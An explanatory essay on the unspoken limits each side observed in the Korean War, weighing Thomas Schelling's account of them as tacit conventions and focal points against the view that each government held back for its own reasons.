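# The Tacit Limits of the Korean War, and Whether AI Limits Could Rest on Convention

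## The Korean War and the limits each side kept

The Korean War began on 25 June 1950, when communist North Korea invaded South Korea, and stopped with an armistice on 27 July 1953. An American-led coalition under the United Nations flag (the UN forces) fought for the South. China fought for the North, as did the Soviet Union, though it did not admit this. Both sides fought a limited war, in which each chose not to use some means or fight in some areas that were open to it, even though no treaty required this. The United States did not drop its atomic bombs or openly bomb China, although Chinese armies entered Korea from China. The Communist side largely avoided attacking the ports, ships and Japanese bases that kept the UN forces supplied.

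### The course of the war

Korea had been a Japanese colony until 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union split it at the 38th parallel to take the surrender of Japanese troops. The two zones became separate states, each claiming the whole peninsula. Kim Il Sung, the North's leader, wanted to unite it by force and needed Soviet help to do so. Stueck (1998), in *The Korean War As History*, uses Chinese and Soviet records to show how carefully Stalin gave that help. Stalin limited his own part in the war before it began. He approved the attack in early April 1950 on condition that Mao Zedong, the leader of Communist China, agree to it, and he told Kim that Mao would have to rescue him if the Americans made trouble.

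The Soviet delegate was boycotting the UN Security Council that summer, so the Council could call on member states to help the South. The help came almost too late, and by mid-September the defenders held only a corner of the peninsula around the port of Pusan. On 15 September, General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander of the UN forces, landed troops at Inchon, near Seoul, far behind the North Korean front, and the invading army fell apart. The UN forces could now achieve the war's original aim of restoring South Korea. But the chance to unite the country proved too tempting, as Ellis (2026) puts it in *The United States and the Causes of War*, and in early October UN forces crossed the 38th parallel and advanced toward the Chinese border.

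China intervened in two stages. *Sanctuary in the Korean War* (Bellamy, 2012), a monograph from the US Army's staff college, gives an estimate that 180,000 Chinese troops slipped into Korea between 13 and 20 October. They first attacked the American Eighth Army on 25 October and broke off the fighting on 6 November. MacArthur saw the pause as an opportunity and on 24 November launched an offensive meant to bring the troops home by Christmas. Within days the Chinese attacked with a much larger force and drove the UN troops back across the 38th parallel, in the longest retreat in American military history. Seoul fell in early January 1951, and UN troops retook it in March.

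In Stueck's account, the fighting could have spread to the region or the world at any moment from that winter to the early summer of 1951. Americans also quarrelled most openly over the limits during those months. MacArthur wanted to carry the war to China and complained in public that President Harry Truman would not let him. Truman dismissed him on 11 April 1951. Two large Chinese offensives failed that April and May, the front settled a little north of the parallel, and armistice talks opened on 10 July. By late November the negotiators had agreed to divide Korea along the line of contact. They could not agree on whether prisoners should be sent home against their will, and the war went on for another twenty months over that question. By Bellamy's count, more than 12,000 American soldiers died in that time.

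### Who fought openly and who did not

The two Koreas, the United States and the other UN contingents fought under their own names. China sent whole armies but called them volunteers. Its opponents did not take the word seriously, but it was still useful. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, notes that China went to war with the United States on terms that did not activate its defence treaty with the Soviet Union.

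The Soviet Union denied fighting at all. Its airmen flew MiG-15 jet fighters from Antung, on the Chinese bank of the Yalu, the river that divides North Korea from Manchuria in northeastern China. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Soviet Pilots over MiG Alley*, the aircraft carried North Korean or Chinese markings, and the pilots had orders to use only Korean phrases on the radio. Under the stress of combat they lapsed into Russian, American pilots heard them, and the Soviet role became an open secret. Slantchev dates their arrival to 1951, but the Soviet fighter corps dated its first missions to November 1950. The figures in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953) add up to more than 60,000 combat sorties, and the corps' commander put its losses at 319 aircraft and 110 pilots.

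The United States and the Soviet Union, then the world's two strongest military powers, fought each other in the air over one part of Korea for more than two and a half years, but they avoided fighting openly or anywhere else.

### What the United States held back

A limit here is a weapon, target or area that a party could use or attack but does not. A line is the boundary of a limit. It can be on a map, like the Yalu, or between kinds of act, like using atomic weapons and using other weapons.

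MacArthur's speech to Congress, eight days after his dismissal, is a convenient list of the American limits because he wanted most of them lifted. In the speech, which appears as Teaching American History's *Address to Congress* (1951), he called for an end to the enemy's protection north of the Yalu, a naval blockade of the Chinese coast, a tighter economic blockade, freedom to fly reconnaissance over Manchuria and coastal China, and the release of the Chinese Nationalist army. The Nationalists had withdrawn to Taiwan after losing China's civil war to Mao, and MacArthur wanted the United States to supply their operations against the mainland. He did not call for the use of atomic weapons, and he accepted the limit on invasion, saying that no man in his right mind would send American ground forces into continental China.

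Truman had given his reasons in a broadcast on the day of the dismissal, printed by Teaching American History as *Report to the American People on Korea* (1951). He used the phrase "limited war" and said that bombing Manchuria and China, or helping the Nationalists land on the mainland, would run a grave risk of starting a general war. He said the purpose of fighting in Korea was to prevent such a war.

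The United States had a second reason not to use the Nationalist troops. George Marshall, the secretary of defense, and Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in closed session that the troops were poorly led, equipped and trained, and that Communist agents might have infiltrated them. Holding back troops because they are expected to perform badly is hardly restraint, so this example of a limit needs qualification.

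Some narrower limits inside North Korea did not last. In February 1951 Marshall and Bradley refused MacArthur permission to bomb the port of Rashin, near the Soviet border, after Secretary of State Dean Acheson warned that the bombs might hit Soviet ships. American bombers struck Rashin that August, under MacArthur's successor. From June 1952 they also attacked the North's big hydroelectric plants, which had been off limits.

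### What the Communist side held back

MacArthur told Congress that China was already committing all the power it could. Most Americans seem to have believed him. The officers who knew better did not want to correct him in public, so they corrected him in secret testimony to two Senate committees that spring. Smithsonian magazine's *The Redacted Testimony That Fully Explains Why General MacArthur Was Fired*, an extract from a book by the historian H. W. Brands, quotes what the censors cut from the published transcript.

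Bradley noted that enemy aircraft had not attacked the UN's front-line troops, its supply lines and ports in Korea, its bases in Japan, or its naval air forces. "We are fighting under rather favorable rules for ourselves," he said. MacArthur's supporters used the word "sanctuary", meaning territory from which one side operates and which the other refrains from attacking, only for Manchuria. Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, pointed out that the UN forces had sanctuaries too. Their main supply base was Japan, nearly everything came through Pusan, and the fleet sailed along both coasts, shelling the shore and launching aircraft, without interference from the Chinese air force.

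Marshall explained that the UN side had much to lose in an exchange of air attacks. It had few airfields with long enough runways, and aircraft stood on them wing-tip to wing-tip. Its trucks and trains ran at all hours, while the Chinese could move supplies only at night. The Joint Chiefs judged that being spared air attack helped their army more than bombing Manchuria would have.

These men were defending a policy they had helped to make, before senators whose support they needed. But they asked for their testimony to stay secret because it exposed American weakness, so they probably did not invent that weakness for effect. Their testimony is better evidence of what the other side did not do than of why it held back. The Soviet Union had about 85 submarines near Korea, by Bradley's figure, and could certainly have used them. It is less clear whether the other side could have mounted air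 attacks on the South, since a MiG-15 carried fuel for only about an hour's flight and Pusan lay at the far end of the peninsula.

Soviet airmen also had orders limiting where they could fly. At first they had to stay between the Yalu and the coast, and later they could operate up to 75 kilometres into North Korea. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* adds that their commanders kept them over Communist-held ground and forbade them to fly over the Yellow Sea, so that UN forces would not capture any of them.

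The economist Thomas Schelling argued that lines of this kind hold because each side expects the other to treat them as lines. He drew up much the same list as Bradley. He wrote in *Arms and Influence*, in passages reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), that the enemy did not attack American ships at sea except from shore batteries, did not attack bases in Japan, and did not bomb anything in South Korea. *The Forgotten War*, from Air & Space Forces Magazine, records that North Korean Yak fighters strafed the airfield at Suwon, south of Seoul, in the first days of the war. Schelling's last item is therefore too strong, and it would be closer to the truth to say that the enemy did no sustained bombing in the South.

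| Side | The limit | Where it was loose |
|---|---|---|
| United States and UN forces | No atomic weapons | American leaders discussed and hinted at their use |
| United States and UN forces | No open bombing of China or the Soviet Union, and no ground troops there | Some pilots crossed the Yalu |
| United States and UN forces | No naval blockade of China | An economic blockade was in force |
| United States and UN forces | No Nationalist Chinese troops in Korea | American commanders doubted their value anyway |
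| China, North Korea, Soviet Union | No sustained air attack on Pusan, the other ports or the UN airfields | North Korean fighters raided airfields early in the war |
| China, North Korea, Soviet Union | No attack on bases in Japan | No notable exception |
| China, North Korea, Soviet Union | No attack on ships at sea | Shore batteries fired on ships within range |
| Soviet Union | No open entry into the war | Soviet airmen fought in disguise |

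### The fighting inside the limits

The war was still very destructive within these limits. Schelling called it restrained only in a very broad sense, since the density of fire and of men was comparable with the campaigns of both world wars and the fighting within the limits was "all out". Vandenberg told the senators that Korea took up 80 to 85 percent of the US Air Force's tactical strength. Emmett O'Donnell, who led the American bombers in the Far East, said in *Testimony before the US Senate* (1951) that he had hoped to open the campaign by burning five major cities, perhaps after a warning. According to Bellamy, in the first months bombers destroyed 70 percent of the strategic military targets in Pyongyang, the North's capital, and 95 percent of those in the port of Wonsan.

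Bellamy puts military casualties (dead, wounded and missing) at about 844,000 for South Korea, 520,000 for North Korea and 140,000 for the UN contingents, and civilian deaths at some 1.5 million. His figure for China, 1.5 to 2 million casualties, is much harder to trust, since China's own count of its dead is just under 200,000. The limits protected Japan, China, the Soviet Union and the sea lanes, but on any of these numbers they did very little for Koreans. MacArthur had a point when he told Congress that confining the war to Korea meant the country it was supposed to save would suffer the full weight of the bombardment.

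### Four terms

In tacit bargaining, parties reach an understanding through their actions and mutual expectations, without an explicit agreement. One of Schelling's examples in the Isegoria extracts is a pair of firms that compete by advertising but not by cutting prices. The managers have not discussed this, but each has watched what the other does and can guess what would follow a price cut.

A focal point is the option that each party expects the other to pick, because it stands out to both. If two friends agree to meet at a large railway station but forget to say where, both will probably wait under the clock. They will do so even if it isn't the most convenient spot for either of them, because each expects the other to think of it.

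A convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to, when another regularity could have worked. Driving on the right is the usual example, since driving on the left works just as well if everyone does it. Drivers also regularly avoid hitting walls, but that is not a convention, because they would do it whatever others did.

Reciprocity means keeping a limit only as long as the other side keeps its own. For example, a man turns his music down at eleven because the family next door does the same, and he stops doing so the first time they play theirs until two. Unlike the driver, who has nothing to gain from switching sides of the road alone, he would like to play his music late.

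Whether the United States would bomb Manchuria depended partly on what the enemy did. In late November 1950 Truman ordered plans for striking the air bases there, for use only if the enemy mounted a major air offensive from them. A few weeks later, according to the US Army history on Korean War Online's *Korean Service*, the State Department wanted the French prime minister, René Pleven, to know that the United States would bomb those bases if large air attacks on UN troops came from them. J. Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff, told the senators that when MacArthur first asked to bomb across the Yalu, an entire corps was about to need evacuation from the port of Hungnam in commercial ships. Collins feared that bombing Manchuria would "release the Russian planes" on the corps.

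That is good evidence of what American leaders feared, but it does not show whether Stalin and Mao saw the limits as an exchange, or whether each side would have stopped in about the same place even if the other had not. Without any understanding between the two sides, Truman's fear of a general war could have kept his bombers south of the Yalu, and Stalin's wish to hide his pilots could have kept them away from the sea. But neither motive explains why the stopping place was a river, or why the rule was to use no atomic bombs rather than a few.

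## The case that the limits were conventions

Thomas Schelling argued that the bombing stopped at a river, and that the rule was to use no atomic bombs rather than a few, because each side could expect the other to recognize those limits without discussion. He first made this argument in March 1957, less than four years after the armistice, in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957). *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) reprinted the article as a chapter and added an appendix on nuclear weapons. Schelling discussed Korea at more length in *Arms and Influence* (1966).

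The argument that the Korean limits were conventions begins with two governments at war. Both want some limit, because each would lose more in an unlimited war than it could hope to gain. Many limits would work, but the governments cannot talk the matter through, so they can settle only on one that each expects the other to recognize. Once they have a limit, each has a reason to keep it, because if it breaks they may not find another in time. On this view, a line thirty miles north of the Yalu could also have worked, if both sides had somehow come to expect it.

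### Why enemies seldom negotiate limits

Schelling gives several reasons why two governments with a common interest in a limit would not simply discuss one. Communication is difficult in wartime, and neither side trusts what the other signs. A government that offers to negotiate may look too eager for peace. It may also want its enemy to fear an unlimited war, since that fear helps keep the enemy cautious. He compares this to two people in a small plane, one of whom refuses to discuss where they would meet if they had to bail out, because the other might fly carelessly if they had a plan.

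The two sides in Korea began armistice negotiations in July 1951. By then the bombers had been stopping at the Yalu for months, and the war had gone on for a year without atomic weapons.

Schelling also doubted that talks remove the need for a conspicuous stopping place. People who bargain face to face often split the difference or settle on a round number, and he thought they do so because each can see that the other also recognizes it as an obvious place to stop. A car salesman who gives $2,507.63 as his rock-bottom price is practically inviting the buyer to ask for $2,500. Someone who has demanded 60 percent of a disputed sum can retreat to 50 and stand firm there, but if he retreats to 49, the other party will expect him to keep going.

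### The puzzles and the map

Schelling tested whether people can coordinate this way by giving a series of puzzles to an informal sample of around forty people. In the simplest, two partners each name heads or tails and win a prize if they name the same one. Of 42 people, 36 said heads. When he asked where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York City, with no place or time arranged, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

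A feature helped people meet only if it was the only one of its kind on the map. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people went to the house and met there. Four people chose crossroads, and each chose a different one. On maps with many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads.

Unlike enemies, these players wanted the same thing, so Schelling changed the heads-or-tails game to give the players conflicting interests. If both said heads, player A won $3 and player B won $2. If both said tails, the prizes were reversed. Sixteen of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's still chose heads. Those B's accepted the smaller prize because they could not see how to coordinate on the larger one.

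In the puzzle most like the Korean War, two players each commanded a force at one of two points on a map that showed roads, buildings and a single river. Each player had to draw the line their troops would occupy, without communicating with the other. Both wanted as much ground as they could get, but both also wanted to avoid a fight. The armies would clash if their lines overlapped, or if the lines left a noticeable gap, because the rules treated unoccupied ground as unstable.

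At one of the two points, 14 of 22 players drew their line along the river, and at the other, 14 of 21 did (the 21 follows from the number of pairings that Schelling reports). The remaining 15 players drew 14 different lines. Pairing each of the eight of them on one side with each of the seven on the other gives 56 pairs, only one of which matches. Over all possible pairs of players, about 43 percent match. A road would have made just as good a boundary in principle, but there were several, and a player who preferred a road could not tell which one his opponent would pick.

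Schelling called his sample unscientific, and it was small, though later experimenters have tested the idea more strictly. He also noted that many of the players lived in New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain why they thought of Grand Central. American and Chinese generals had much less in common than these players did. He said the limits in Korea and the restraint over gas in the Second World War were better evidence than his puzzles that war can be limited. He thought the puzzles were useful, more narrowly, for suggesting what kind of limit the two sides in a war are likely to find.

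The map game also differs from Korea in that its players had to draw the same line, while the two sides in Korea observed different limits. The Americans kept their bombs south of the Yalu, and the Communists kept away from Pusan, Japan and the ships at sea. Each side had to look at where the other side was fighting and work out where the other side meant to stop, and they had months to do this, unlike Schelling's players.

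### What a conspicuous line is worth

Some invented numbers show how much a conspicuous line can reduce losses. Suppose there are ten possible lines. Each side loses 10 if both settle on the same line, and 100 if they settle on different ones, because the fighting then spreads. Sides that choose at random will match one time in ten, so each side's expected loss is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 91.

Now suppose that one of the ten lines is a river. Each side picks the river with probability 0.8, and otherwise picks one of the other nine lines at random. Both pick the river with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and they match on another line with probability 9 × (0.2/9)², or about 0.004. So they match about 64 percent of the time, and the expected loss falls to 0.644 × 10 + 0.356 × 100, or about 42.

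| How the two sides choose | Chance that they match | Expected loss to each |
|---|---|---|
| At random among ten lines | 10% | 91 |
| Like the players in Schelling's map game | 43% | 62 |
| River with probability 0.8, otherwise at random | 64% | 42 |

The river can serve as a limit without being fair or sensible. Suppose one side loses 20 instead of 10 when both stop at the river, because the enemy can keep his aircraft safely on the far bank. That side's expected loss rises from 42 to about 48, still only a little over half of what it would lose by choosing at random. This is roughly the position of an American commander who resented the Manchurian sanctuary but had no other line to offer that the Chinese were likely to recognize. Schelling likewise concluded from his puzzles that parties who cannot communicate must be ready to accept a solution that discriminates against one of them, or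 even one that is a needless nuisance to both.

The economist Roger Myerson has put the argument into the terms of game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only his own choice. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes a game in which two people decide whether to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 50. If both are aggressive, each gets 20. A friendly player who meets an aggressive one gets nothing, while the aggressive one gets 40. The best reply to friendliness is friendliness and the best reply to aggression is aggression, so the game has an equilibrium of each kind. (It has a third, in which the players choose at random with certain odds.)

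The players cannot work out from the payoffs alone which equilibrium to expect. If something in their surroundings or history draws attention to one equilibrium, both may come to expect it, and then each does best by acting as expected. A bad pattern can last in the same way as a good one. Where everyone expects aggression, a player who tries friendliness on his own cuts his payoff from 20 to zero. Similarly, for a government that wants a limited war, holding back is a good policy only if it can expect the enemy to hold back too.

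### Why "none" works and "some" does not

Schelling's favourite comparison is gas. The main European enemies in the Second World War did not use it against each other on the battlefield, although they kept to few other limits. They had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons, but Schelling did not think the treaty explained their restraint. He thought that it offered both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to, and that each side knew the other would use gas if it did.

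He then asked whether the two sides could have found another rule. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for a defending army, or only after a warning. Some of these rules would have made sense, and some might have been fairer. But unlike "no gas," they would have required each side to guess which rule the other had in mind, and a wrong guess at the start might have ruined the chance of any limit.

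The same reasoning applies to atomic weapons. If ten bombs are acceptable, it is hard to say why eleven are not. If a side is allowed to use them on airfields, it may soon want to use them on bridges, and once it has hit one especially important bridge, it will find another that is nearly as important. Schelling thought that an unprecedented act takes a great deal of argument and soul-searching the first time and much less the second, when the enemy will expect it anyway.

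He applied this to soldiers too. China could have sent two divisions to Korea and stopped there, but an American commander who identified them would have had no reason to believe that a third was not on its way, or that sending a third would require a major new decision by China. Both sides could observe a limit of no Chinese troops but not one of some Chinese troops, and when China did intervene, it sent a large force.

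The theory risks being circular, because anyone can call a line conspicuous after it has held. Schelling proposed a test that partly answers this objection. Several people, without conferring, each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They may limit the size of the weapons, the targets, the rate of use, who may use them, or anything else, and they may also write "no limits" or "no nuclear weapons". They win a prize only if they all write the same thing. He predicted that people who wrote simple, all-or-none limits would match others, while people who wrote anything more elaborate would match few or none.

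The test matters because it defines "obvious" independently of how a war turned out. An investigator could run it before a war, or on people who know nothing about Korea. But it is weak evidence. In 1960 Schelling gave his prediction without reporting a result, and in *Arms and Influence* he suggested that readers try a version on a friend but said only that the results are usually suggestive. He did not claim that the test proves which limits will last, and its participants, who want a prize for matching answers, are in a different position from a general who wants to win.

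### How one side can read the other's limits

Since the sides in Korea did not discuss their limits, each had to show its own through its actions. Schelling imagines a map with a pin for every place where a bomb has fallen. If all the pins are south of a river, the enemy will notice the limit, even if the bombing has reached the river at only a few points. If they are all south of some irregular line that the Americans have drawn on their own map, the enemy will see only a puzzling scatter of pins.

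The Yalu was easy to recognize as a limit because it was both a river and a national boundary. As Schelling puts it, the two sides only had to accept the Yalu, whereas one of them would have had to propose a line a few miles to the north or south. After several months without a bomb beyond the river, the Chinese could reasonably expect none the next day, but a single raid on the far bank would have led them to expect more.

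A government also has to be able to enforce a limit on its own forces. A pilot is less likely to cross a river or coastline by mistake than an arbitrary line on a chart, because he can see it. A ban on a whole class of weapon is easier to enforce than a list of forbidden targets, which men may misjudge or ignore in combat. Governments would therefore have an administrative reason to favour rivers and total bans even if the enemy were paying no attention.

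For the Communist side, Schelling relies on Morton Halperin, who wrote a 1963 book on limited war. According to Halperin, the Chinese were willing to bomb South Korea, but only with aircraft that took off from North Korean airfields, and UN bombing kept those airfields mostly out of use. Schelling found this an especially vivid case of reciprocity. If Halperin is right, the Chinese were treating their own bases north of the river as a different class of territory, just as the Americans were. This is stronger evidence of a convention than the absence of raids on Pusan, because a shortage of fuel or bombers would not by itself explain why the Chinese cared which country their aircraft took off from.

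### What keeps a side from crossing

A commander may gain a great deal by sending his bombers over a river. A theory of the limits therefore has to explain both how the two sides found the line and why a side that would gain from crossing it does not.

Schelling's answer is that breaking a limit may destroy it, and that the next limit may be worse for both sides or may not exist. A side therefore keeps to the line as long as

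gain from crossing < physical cost of crossing + (chance of collapse × cost of collapse).

A wide river can be physically hard for an army on foot to cross. It is almost no obstacle to a bomber, so for a bomber nearly everything depends on the last term.

How much more each side loses if the limit collapses depends on what other lines are available. In the example with ten lines, each side loses 10 while the limit holds. If it breaks and no other line stands out, the two sides go back to choosing at random and the expected loss rises to 91, an increase of 81. A raid that gains 9 is then worth making only if the chance of collapse is below one in nine. If there is another conspicuous line further on, the expected loss rises only to 42, an increase of 32, and the raid is worth making if the chance of collapse is below 28 percent.

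A limit is therefore strongest when there is no obvious place to stop beyond it. Schelling used the Soviet border as an example. A Western army that crossed it would have had no recognizable place to stop further in, so the Soviet government could hardly have treated even a shallow advance as a minor incident. He was pessimistic about atomic weapons for the same reason, and thought the main inhibition against using them might disappear once they were first used in a limited war.

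Schelling thought that even a small crossing could cause the limits to collapse, because the enemy would consider what it would concede by doing nothing as well as the damage. If the Chinese had ignored a deliberate American raid on Manchuria, they would have shown that Manchuria was open to attack. The more conspicuous the line, the more they would have conceded by not responding. The same conspicuousness that helps the sides find a line therefore also makes it dangerous to cross.

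He added that breaking one limit can weaken the others, because it shows that neither side can take them for granted. He wondered whether some of the sanctuaries in limited war were by-products of the ban on atomic weapons. One of his examples was that an enemy who had left warships alone might not continue to do so after the first atomic bomb.

In the notes to his article, Myerson works through a similar case. Two players first meet in a game where each is tempted to betray the other. Each gets 3 if both show restraint, but a player who betrays alone gets 5. In a second game, each gets 5 if they trust each other and 2 if they distrust each other. If both understand that a betrayal in the first game will end their trust in the second, a traitor would gain 2 now but lose 3 later, so neither betrays the other.

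But if a betrayal destroys the trust only some of the time, restraint holds only when the chance of destroying it is above two thirds. And if the players play only the first game, restraint fails, because each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. A conspicuous landmark or a tradition can help two sides agree where to stop, but only if each already has an interest in stopping as long as the other does.

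The condition failed when China entered the war. The absence of Chinese troops was as clear a limit as any in Korea, and it lasted less than four months. In passages that Isegoria reprints, Schelling attributed the intervention mainly to tactical need, since the Americans were about to conquer all of Korea. He saw no sudden change in American conduct that had released the Chinese from an obligation to stay out. Mao probably had too much to gain from intervening to observe the limit.

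### What marks a line and what gives it authority

The lines in Korea did have a physical basis. Schelling said that the physical configuration of Korea must have helped to make geographical limits possible, because water surrounded most of the fighting and a river, the Yalu, marked the northern boundary. Atomic bombs also differ physically from ordinary ones. If the limits rested on geography and on the power of the weapons, convention may seem to explain little about them.

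He answers by separating what marks a limit from what gives it authority. A limit usually has to correspond to some physical, legal or moral difference for both sides to notice it. But "the authority is in the expectations themselves", not in the thing they are attached to. He calls such limits legalistic rather than legal. No law obliged the Chinese to retaliate if American forces crossed the Yalu, and they would not have lost any legal right by tolerating an occasional crossing.

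Property works in a similar way. Myerson's notes describe a game in which two people each choose whether to claim a valuable object or give way. If only one claims it, he gets 9 and the other gets nothing. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. When both expect the first person to claim it, the second does best to give way, and the first does best to give way if they expect the second to claim it. Only their expectations differ between the two cases. People can transfer a house with a signature or a handshake because this changes who everyone expects to claim it.

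For the Yalu, this answer is persuasive when applied to aircraft. Schelling points out that an airfield north of the river differed only slightly in logistics from one to the south, and that the aircraft using or attacking it did not need a bridge. If the river stopped the bombers, it was because of what people thought would follow from crossing it. The answer is less persuasive for ground troops, since a river is an obstacle to an army and a good place to defend.

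The answer is weaker still for atomic weapons, at least in 1950. Schelling wrote that there was no physical or military reason to treat a nuclear explosion differently from an explosion of TNT. But in the 1960 appendix he wrote that the development of small nuclear weapons, which ground troops could use, had removed most of the technical basis for the distinction. That basis must have been firmer before such weapons existed, when atomic bombs were like the ones that had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He also accepted that many people around the world felt revulsion against nuclear weapons, which gave governments a political reason to avoid them whatever the enemy expected.

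The appeal to tradition has a similar problem with dates. Schelling argued that atomic weapons are different because of "a powerful tradition that they are different". President Lyndon Johnson could point to nineteen years without their use when he said in 1964 that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, but fewer than five years had passed when the Korean War began. Schelling gave the war much of the credit for creating the tradition, so the tradition can't also explain why the United States held back in Korea. To explain that, he has to rely on the simplicity of "none" as a limit. How much that simplicity counted in Washington has to be judged from the record on atomic weapons.

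Still, we can tell marks and authority apart in practice by asking what could weaken or strengthen a limit without changing anything physical. Schelling suggested that a government wanting more freedom to use nuclear weapons could set them off in large earth-moving projects until people got used to them. A government wanting less freedom could agree to suspend nuclear tests, or just discuss suspending them at length. In the passages that Isegoria reprints, he went further, saying that a United States which wanted to treat these weapons as ordinary would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without any military need. None of these steps would change what a bomb does to a city, so they make sense only if the limit depends at least partly on what people expect.

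However, these proposals and thought experiments only show what would be true if Schelling is right about expectations. In the preface to *Arms and Influence*, he says he usually uses historical examples as illustration, not evidence. His case for Korea rests mostly on the pattern of the fighting, with its rivers, coastlines and rules of "none", and much less on what the leaders of either side were thinking. That pattern would look the same if Truman had stopped his bombers at the Yalu only because he feared the Soviet air force.

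## The case that each side limited itself for its own reasons

The main rival to Schelling's account starts from that fear of the Soviet air force. On this view, the limits in Korea came from separate decisions. Washington, Beijing and Moscow each held back because they judged that the losses from a wider war would be too great. None of them had to guess which stopping place the enemy would find obvious. American bombers would, on this view, have stayed out of China even if its border with Korea had run through unmarked hills.

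Schelling agreed with part of this. His theory assumes that both sides want some limit, and in the extracts on Isegoria he describes a war in which people worried even more about the violence held in reserve than about the fighting. The two views differ on whether fear and scarcity alone explain the limits, or whether they also depended on what each side expected of the other.

Suppose the United States would gain 10 from raids on Manchuria. It would lose 7 because diverting the bombers would weaken the defence of Europe, and 5 because the raids would upset its allies. That is a net loss of 2 before counting any Chinese response, so the United States stays out whatever China does. If new bombers then reduce the loss in Europe from 7 to 3, the raids bring a net gain of 2, and a government weighing only these effects should start bombing.

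The fear of Soviet entry is harder to classify, because Stalin might have entered the war for either of two reasons. He might have reacted to the damage, once American bombing threatened to cripple his ally. In that case, ten raids would have been far more dangerous than one, and it would hardly have mattered whether they crossed the Yalu. Or he might have reacted to the crossing of a recognized line, in which case the first raid would have been dangerous even if it hit nothing. An American official who said that bombing Manchuria risked a general war could have meant either.

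### Washington's reasons

The United States put Europe first. Costlow (2025) writes in *Opportunistic Aggression in the Past and Lessons for Today* that American officials were alert to Soviet aggression well before June 1950 but expected it mainly in Europe, where the Soviet Union had backed a coup in Czechoslovakia and blockaded Berlin in 1948. Gibby writes in *National Policy and Military Strategy* that Truman and the Joint Chiefs tried to win in Korea "on the cheap" and gave MacArthur only enough for a holding action. Bradley said in 1951 that a war with China would be "the wrong war, at the wrong place, at the wrong time", and against the wrong enemy.

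The Air Force was also short of bombers. The war in Korea already took up most of its tactical strength, so a second air campaign over China would have used aircraft that the United States wanted to keep for a war with the Soviet Union.

The allies had troops in Korea and, according to Gibby, desperately wanted to avoid a wider war. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, went to Washington in December 1950 to press for restraint. In March 1951, while Truman was assuring the allies that he wanted a negotiated settlement, MacArthur publicly threatened China with destruction. The United States also needed several of these governments to help defend Europe, so it could not easily ignore their views on Korea.

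Fear of Soviet or Chinese entry affected American orders. In September 1950 the Joint Chiefs allowed MacArthur to operate north of the 38th parallel on condition that neither power intervened. In May 1951 the policy paper NSC 48/5 told American commanders to avoid a general war and seek a political settlement.

General Matthew Ridgway, who replaced MacArthur in April 1951, also held back inside Korea, where there was no line to keep to. He planned short, limited attacks to hurt the Chinese "just enough", in Gibby's words, but not so much that they might escalate. Schelling's theory doesn't easily explain this, because he thought that enemies have trouble recognizing a limit of degree. The Chinese could hardly have known how much punishment Ridgway considered enough. His restraint makes more sense as a private judgment about risk, though he also wanted to save his own troops.

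All these reasons would have applied even if the Communist side had shown no restraint. But they don't explain as well why the limit on bombing China took the form it did. A shortage of bombers is a reason to make few raids on Manchuria, perhaps only on the most dangerous airfields, but not to make none. Allied pressure explains the limit better, because an ally can object to a raid of any size. But in that case the Yalu may have served as a conspicuous line in Washington's dealings with its allies, who also needed a simple way to tell whether the Americans were keeping their word.

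### Beijing's and Moscow's reasons

China had less military power to hold back. Its air force was less than a year old when its armies entered Korea, and its government had only just won a civil war. Chinese generals later largely agreed that their soldiers' fighting spirit could not make up for the UN forces' advantages in firepower, supplies and air support. China therefore had good reason to avoid any step that might lead the United States to bomb its railways and factories.

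China's military weakness is probably enough to explain why its bombers did not attack Pusan or Japan. It does less to explain why, as Halperin claims, they would have bombed the South, but only from North Korean airfields.

Stalin had much to gain from a war that stayed in Korea. Stueck thinks he neither wanted nor expected the Americans to fight on his border, but accepted the risk partly because intervention in Asia would draw their resources away from Europe. The war would also keep China isolated from the West, when Stalin worried that Mao might seek relations with Washington. If those were his motives, a long war in Korea would have suited him, as long as the Chinese did most of the fighting. He would still have wanted to avoid an open war with the United States, so he had reason to disguise his pilots and keep his submarines out whether or not Truman spared Manchuria.

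Neither view fully explains the disguise, however. The political scientist Austin Carson, in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), treats secrecy as a way for adversaries to create lasting limits in war. Stalin could hide his pilots for his own reasons, but once American airmen had heard them speaking Russian, the secret also depended on Washington keeping quiet.

### How far Halperin and Foot depart from Schelling

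Morton Halperin, who had written a book on arms control with Schelling in 1961, examined the Korean limits in an article, *The limiting process in the Korean war* (1963), and in a book on limited war published the same year. Schelling begins with two sides that need to find the same stopping place, while Halperin gives more weight to what each side wants from the war.

Pruitt (1984), in *Limited War*, quotes the book's claim that major powers join a local war for the political effects they expect, not for the direct benefits of winning battles. If the United States was fighting mainly to show its allies that it would resist aggression, raids across the Yalu into Manchuria might have helped the army in Korea but defeated the purpose of the war, by convincing the allies that Washington would drag them into a larger one. The United States would then have had a reason to hold back even if China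 had given it nothing in return.

Halperin therefore supplies motives that Schelling mostly takes for granted. He does not dismiss reciprocity, and Schelling took the airfields, one of his best examples of reciprocity, from Halperin's book. The two accounts are compatible if each government's aims explain why it wanted a limit and mutual expectations explain which limit it kept.

Historian Rosemary Foot's *The Wrong War* (1985) departs further from the picture of an established convention. It concentrates on the debate in the United States over extending the war, and shows that this debate was much longer and fiercer than earlier accounts had suggested. Its length suggests that the Americans were not following a convention, since people who follow one do not usually spend three years arguing about whether to drop it.

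Her evidence is also a problem for a simple version of the rival view. If a wider war had obviously not been worth fighting, officials would have had little to debate. Their long debate suggests that the choice was close, or at least seemed close to many of them. Even a small additional reason to stop at the Yalu could then have mattered, and an expectation that the enemy would respond to a crossing might have been such a reason.

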